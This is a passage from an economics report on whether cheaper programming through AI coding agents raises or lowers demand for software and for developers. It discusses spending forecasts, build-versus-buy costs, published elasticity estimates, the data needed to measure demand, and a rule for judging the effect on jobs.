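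The two main explanations for the flat totals are that the new apps are poor and that good ones are lost among so many others. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which is right, and their data end barely a year after the agents appeared. If the apps are poor, testing and improving them might be profitable, which would create work for developers. If people have no time for more apps, better ones would mostly take users from existing ones.

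Price can play little part in either explanation, because nine in ten iPhone apps were already free by 2013. The surge in releases gave consumers more variety but did not lead them to use more apps. This is weak evidence of how they would respond to lower prices, and weaker still for business software, which Demirer and colleagues did not cover. Websites are even harder to study, because nobody reviews and lists new ones as Apple does with apps.

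### What companies are spending

Companies are spending far more on software. *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports Gartner's October 2026 forecast, which draws on the sales of more than 1,000 vendors.

| Worldwide spending | 2026 | Growth in 2026 | Forecast growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $1,464 billion | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| IT services | $1,557 billion | 4.4% | 4.9% |
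| Rented computing infrastructure | $292 billion | 31.3% | 25.7% |
| Data centre systems | $879 billion | 73.8% | 55.5% |

Software prices are rising, which makes spending growth of 15 percent weaker evidence against saturation. Owen (2026), in *What Gartner's 2027 software forecast means for buyers*, relays the view of SaaStr, a publication for software companies, that a good part of the growth comes from higher prices for the same number of users and extra charges for AI features. If prices rise 9 percent in 2027, for example, spending growth of 14.6 percent leaves only about 5 percent for growth in quantity. SaaStr did not measure the split, so the true figure could be quite different.

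If SaaStr is right, existing customers keep their subscriptions when prices rise, so their demand is inelastic, at least in the short run, and a price cut would sell them little extra software. But some may stay only because moving their data to another product is expensive, and that would not stop new customers from responding to a lower price.

Spending on services matters more to many developers than spending on software. Services include custom software written by contractors, as well as support and outsourcing, and nearly a third of American coders work in those contractors' industry. The 4.4 percent growth in services spending is less than a third of the growth in software spending. Some software spending also goes to AI models, whose cost is mostly computing rather than developers' pay.

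Cheaper machines added to the demand for programs from the 1950s onwards, but hardware is now getting more expensive. Demand from data centres more than doubled the price of memory in the year to October 2026, which raised the prices of servers, phones and personal computers. Gartner expects this to suppress customers' demand.

American national accounts show no move away from buying software. According to Malo and colleagues, packaged software rose from 46.3 percent of software investment in 2022 to 49.6 percent in 2025, while software that companies wrote for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent. Custom software, the remainder, fell from about 40 to 37 percent. But because statisticians value in-house software by developers' pay, a large rise in the amount companies write for themselves might not show up in these shares.

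### Customers who build their own software

Cheap code lets some customers write the programs they would otherwise buy. Demand for software can then rise while demand for developers falls. Malo and colleagues describe the choice as a comparison of total costs over the time the customer needs the program:

cost of buying = subscription + integration + administration + cost of being tied to the vendor

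cost of building = writing + checking + moving the data + hosting and maintenance + expected cost of failures

They then add an allowance for things that are hard to price, such as convenience and trust. Customers have reason to build when their total is lower. In the example below, a department of 40 people needs a screen recorder for three years, and the subscription costs $15 per person per month.

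| Cost over three years | Buy | Build without agents | Build with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $21,600 | | |
| Integration and administration | $2,000 | | |
| Writing the program | | $20,000 | $3,000 |
| Checking it | | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Hosting and maintenance | | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Expected cost of failures | | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $23,600 | $38,000 | $21,000 |

Agents cut the cost of writing the code by 85 percent but the total cost by only 45 percent, which makes building slightly cheaper than buying. If the department's version breaks more often and the expected cost of failures rises to $5,000, buying is cheaper again. Malo and colleagues therefore expect customers to replace small, self-contained programs first, and expect large, regulated or closely connected systems to be much harder to replace.

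The effect on developers depends on who builds the software. Suppose a quarter of the subscription, $5,400, would have paid the vendor's developers. If the department's own developers build the recorder, most of the $19,000 for writing, checking, hosting and maintenance pays for their time, which is around three times as much. Building separately gives up the saving from sharing one program among many buyers, so it can create development work even with much better tools. If an office manager builds the recorder by describing it to an agent, no developer earns anything from it, as happened when accountants took up spreadsheets.

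Surveys show that some customers have begun to make this choice. The consulting firm McKinsey received 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. Thirty-two percent said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build the functions with coding agents. That could mean one small tool or a major system. McKinsey did not check whether the replacements worked, and the figure does not show whether developers or other staff built them.

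Public attempts to replace commercial programs are impressive but unfinished. In one project, called Craft, developers and their agents wrote 2.6 million lines of code in twelve days, producing early versions of twelve programs aimed at products such as Photoshop, Word and Excel. According to the project's own plans, the median program was 50 percent ready for real work. Malo and colleagues studied a product already in use, Bruno, a free tool for testing how programs exchange data. They found that it had reached 54 percent as many Homebrew installations as its commercial rival, Postman. Postman's own installations had more than doubled since 2019, so Bruno may have enlarged the market as well as taking a share of it.

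Freelance marketplaces, where many small customers go for small jobs, look weaker. In its latest reported quarter, Fiverr had 21.9 percent fewer active buyers and 15.5 percent less marketplace revenue than a year earlier, and its managers partly blamed AI. Its rival Upwork lost 4.1 percent of its clients. Both sites also sell design, writing and other work, so these figures do not measure programming alone. They are consistent with some customers now doing simple work themselves, and they are hard to reconcile with a large rise in orders from small businesses.

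Customers could also switch quickly once they trust the tools. Developers posted about 113,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow in 2022 and 986 in September 2026. Questions were already declining before ChatGPT, but the speed of the later fall suggests yearly spending figures may give little warning. Malo and colleagues propose two checks. By 2028, surveys should show whether the share of in-house builders replacing a paid vendor has risen above 18.6 percent. By 2031, vendors whose products are easy to copy should be losing users or cutting prices compared with other vendors. If neither happens while AI keeps improving, customers were paying largely for things other than code, such as support and reliability.

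### Existing estimates of price elasticity

No existing figure measures how much more software customers order when programming alone gets cheaper. The table lists the closest figures from the evidence on earlier waves and on AI.

| Market and date | Elasticity | Method | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| American software, 2003–2025 | 2.2 | Bessen's growth in output (9.3 percent a year) divided by growth in output per developer (about 4.2 percent a year) | New devices, networks and higher incomes, which also raised output |
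| Start-ups exposed to cloud computing, 2002–2010 | 1.7 | Rise in first funding rounds after Amazon made servers cheaper | The response to cheaper programming, and jobs |
| Android apps, 2012 | No detectable response | Price changes compared with downloads for 160,000 apps | Most of the response, because few prices changed and Google gave downloads in broad bands |
| Large firms with Copilot, 2023–2025 | 0.6 to 0.7 | Change in technical headcount compared with an assumed 26 percent gain in productivity | Orders from the rest of the market; the margin of error runs from about 0 to 1.4 |
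| Developers' work, 2023 | 0.25 | Assumed by Mann for a forecast | Any measurement |

The figures range from 0.25 to 2.2. The lowest would mean that better tools cause large job losses, and the highest that they cause strong job growth. The figures differ mainly because of what each leaves out.

Elasticities for packaged software are also hard to interpret because buyers can switch between rival products. If one accounting program cuts its price by 10 percent and sells 30 percent more copies, its elasticity is about 3, but most of the new customers may have left a competitor. The elasticity for accounting software as a whole could be close to zero. Estimates for a single app have the same weakness. In business technology, elasticity is easier to estimate for computers than for programs, because statisticians can adjust a computer's price for its speed and memory. But computers complement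 software, so their elasticity helps explain shifts in software demand and is of little use for estimating the response to cheaper code.

### Imas's proposal and the missing data

University of Chicago economist Alex Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more economic data in real time, according to The Argument, which reported that other economists share his urgency. MIT Technology Review reported in April 2026 that he wants the effort to include price elasticities across the whole economy. Most measures of AI's effect on jobs focus on which tasks AI could do. Two occupations can be equally exposed on those measures but have opposite prospects if lower prices greatly increase demand for only one of them.

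Economists can estimate elasticities for groceries because supermarket scanners record the price and quantity of every sale. Software has no such record, and anyone compiling one for the whole economy would first have to decide what counts as a unit of software. The table lists the data that would settle whether software markets are saturated, who holds them, and what saturation would look like.

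| Data | Who holds them | Result that would indicate saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Price per unit of delivered function | Contractors, large buyers and groups that collect project records | Price falls 20 percent and customers order less than 25 percent more |
| Quantities by use | Software vendors, Apple and Google, and employers' sign-on systems | Companies install more functions, but their staff and automated processes use no more of them |
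| Backlogs and rejected projects, with costs | Companies' finance and technology departments, and public purchasing bodies | Few rejected projects would become worthwhile at a lower cost |
| Developers' share of total cost | Company accounts and payrolls, which statistical agencies could survey | The share is so small that no plausible elasticity could make up for the labour saved |
| Randomised or staggered price cuts | Contractors, software vendors, sellers of AI tools, and governments that subsidise software | Customers offered the lower price spend less on software in total than those still waiting |

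Prices per line of code or per hour would mislead, because AI produces lines almost for free and changes how much gets done in an hour. The function point, a unit engineers use, is better because it counts what a program does for its users, such as the forms it accepts and the reports it produces. It doesn't measure how well the program does these things, so a buyer would also have to record failures and the cost of fixing them. The 25 percent in the table is the break-even point because, when the price falls by 20 percent, buying 25 percent more leaves spending unchanged.

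Researchers could estimate the elasticity of demand from rejected projects, without waiting for prices to fall. Suppose a company approves 100 projects of similar size in a year and rejects 60, and its finance department has estimated what each rejected project would cost and what it would earn or save. If eight of the 60 would have been worth doing at a 10 percent lower cost, orders would rise 8 percent and the elasticity would be about 0.8. If 20 would have been worth doing, the elasticity would be about 2. In Bessen's model, these projects are the uses whose value lies just below the current price.

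Backlogs, though, should count only requests with a cost and an expected benefit, unlike the nearly free requests of the early 1980s. Fixed budgets can also mislead, because a technology department that must spend $10 million a year will order more projects when they get cheaper. That looks like an elasticity of exactly 1, whatever the projects are worth. And some projects fail because there is no manager to run them, which cheaper programming does not change.

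A randomized price experiment would be the strongest evidence, because it separates the effect of price from other influences. A contractor with 400 clients could offer half of them, chosen at random, a 20 percent discount now, and give the rest the same discount two years later. The researchers would need each client's total software spending, including work by other suppliers and its own staff, to avoid counting work taken from a competitor as new demand. The experiment would need to run for several years, since customers take time to think of new uses. Even then, one contractor's clients might not represent small businesses that have never ordered software.

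Sellers of AI tools have some of the data such a study needs. Raymond and Dillon could use GitHub's licence data to see when large firms adopted AI coding tools because Copilot had little competition among such firms until mid-2025. Companies now choose among several agents, so a similar study would need records from rival vendors. It would also need data on what each company spends on software and how many functions it receives.

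### A decision rule

With those data, three numbers would show whether better tools add or remove jobs in a market:

elasticity of demand × developers' share of cost × pass-through.

A small gain in productivity raises employment if the price elasticity of demand for software is above 1 and reduces it if the elasticity is below 1. A 10 percent gain changes employment by roughly 10 percent × (elasticity − 1). To tell whether the market is saturated, researchers need an estimate that isolates the effect of price and whose whole margin of error falls on one side of 1.

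| Market | Developers' share of cost | Pass-through | Elasticity, with margin of error | Result | Effect of better tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom software, small trial | 60% | 90% | 1.6 to 2.8 | 0.86 to 1.51 | Undecided |
| Custom software, larger trial | 60% | 90% | 2.0 to 2.4 | 1.08 to 1.30 | More jobs |
| Hospital systems | 25% | 80% | 2.0 to 2.4 | 0.40 to 0.48 | Fewer jobs |

In this invented example, the small trial has a central estimate of 2.2, which would normally count as strongly elastic demand, but its margin of error extends below about 1.85, the elasticity above which better tools add jobs in custom software. The larger trial settles whether the elasticity is above that threshold. Hospitals respond to prices just as strongly, but most of their money goes on moving records, training staff and checking security, so their elasticity would have to exceed 5 for better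 tools to add jobs. With an elasticity of 2.2, a 10 percent gain in productivity would lead hospitals to order more systems but still remove about 5.6 percent of the developers' jobs.
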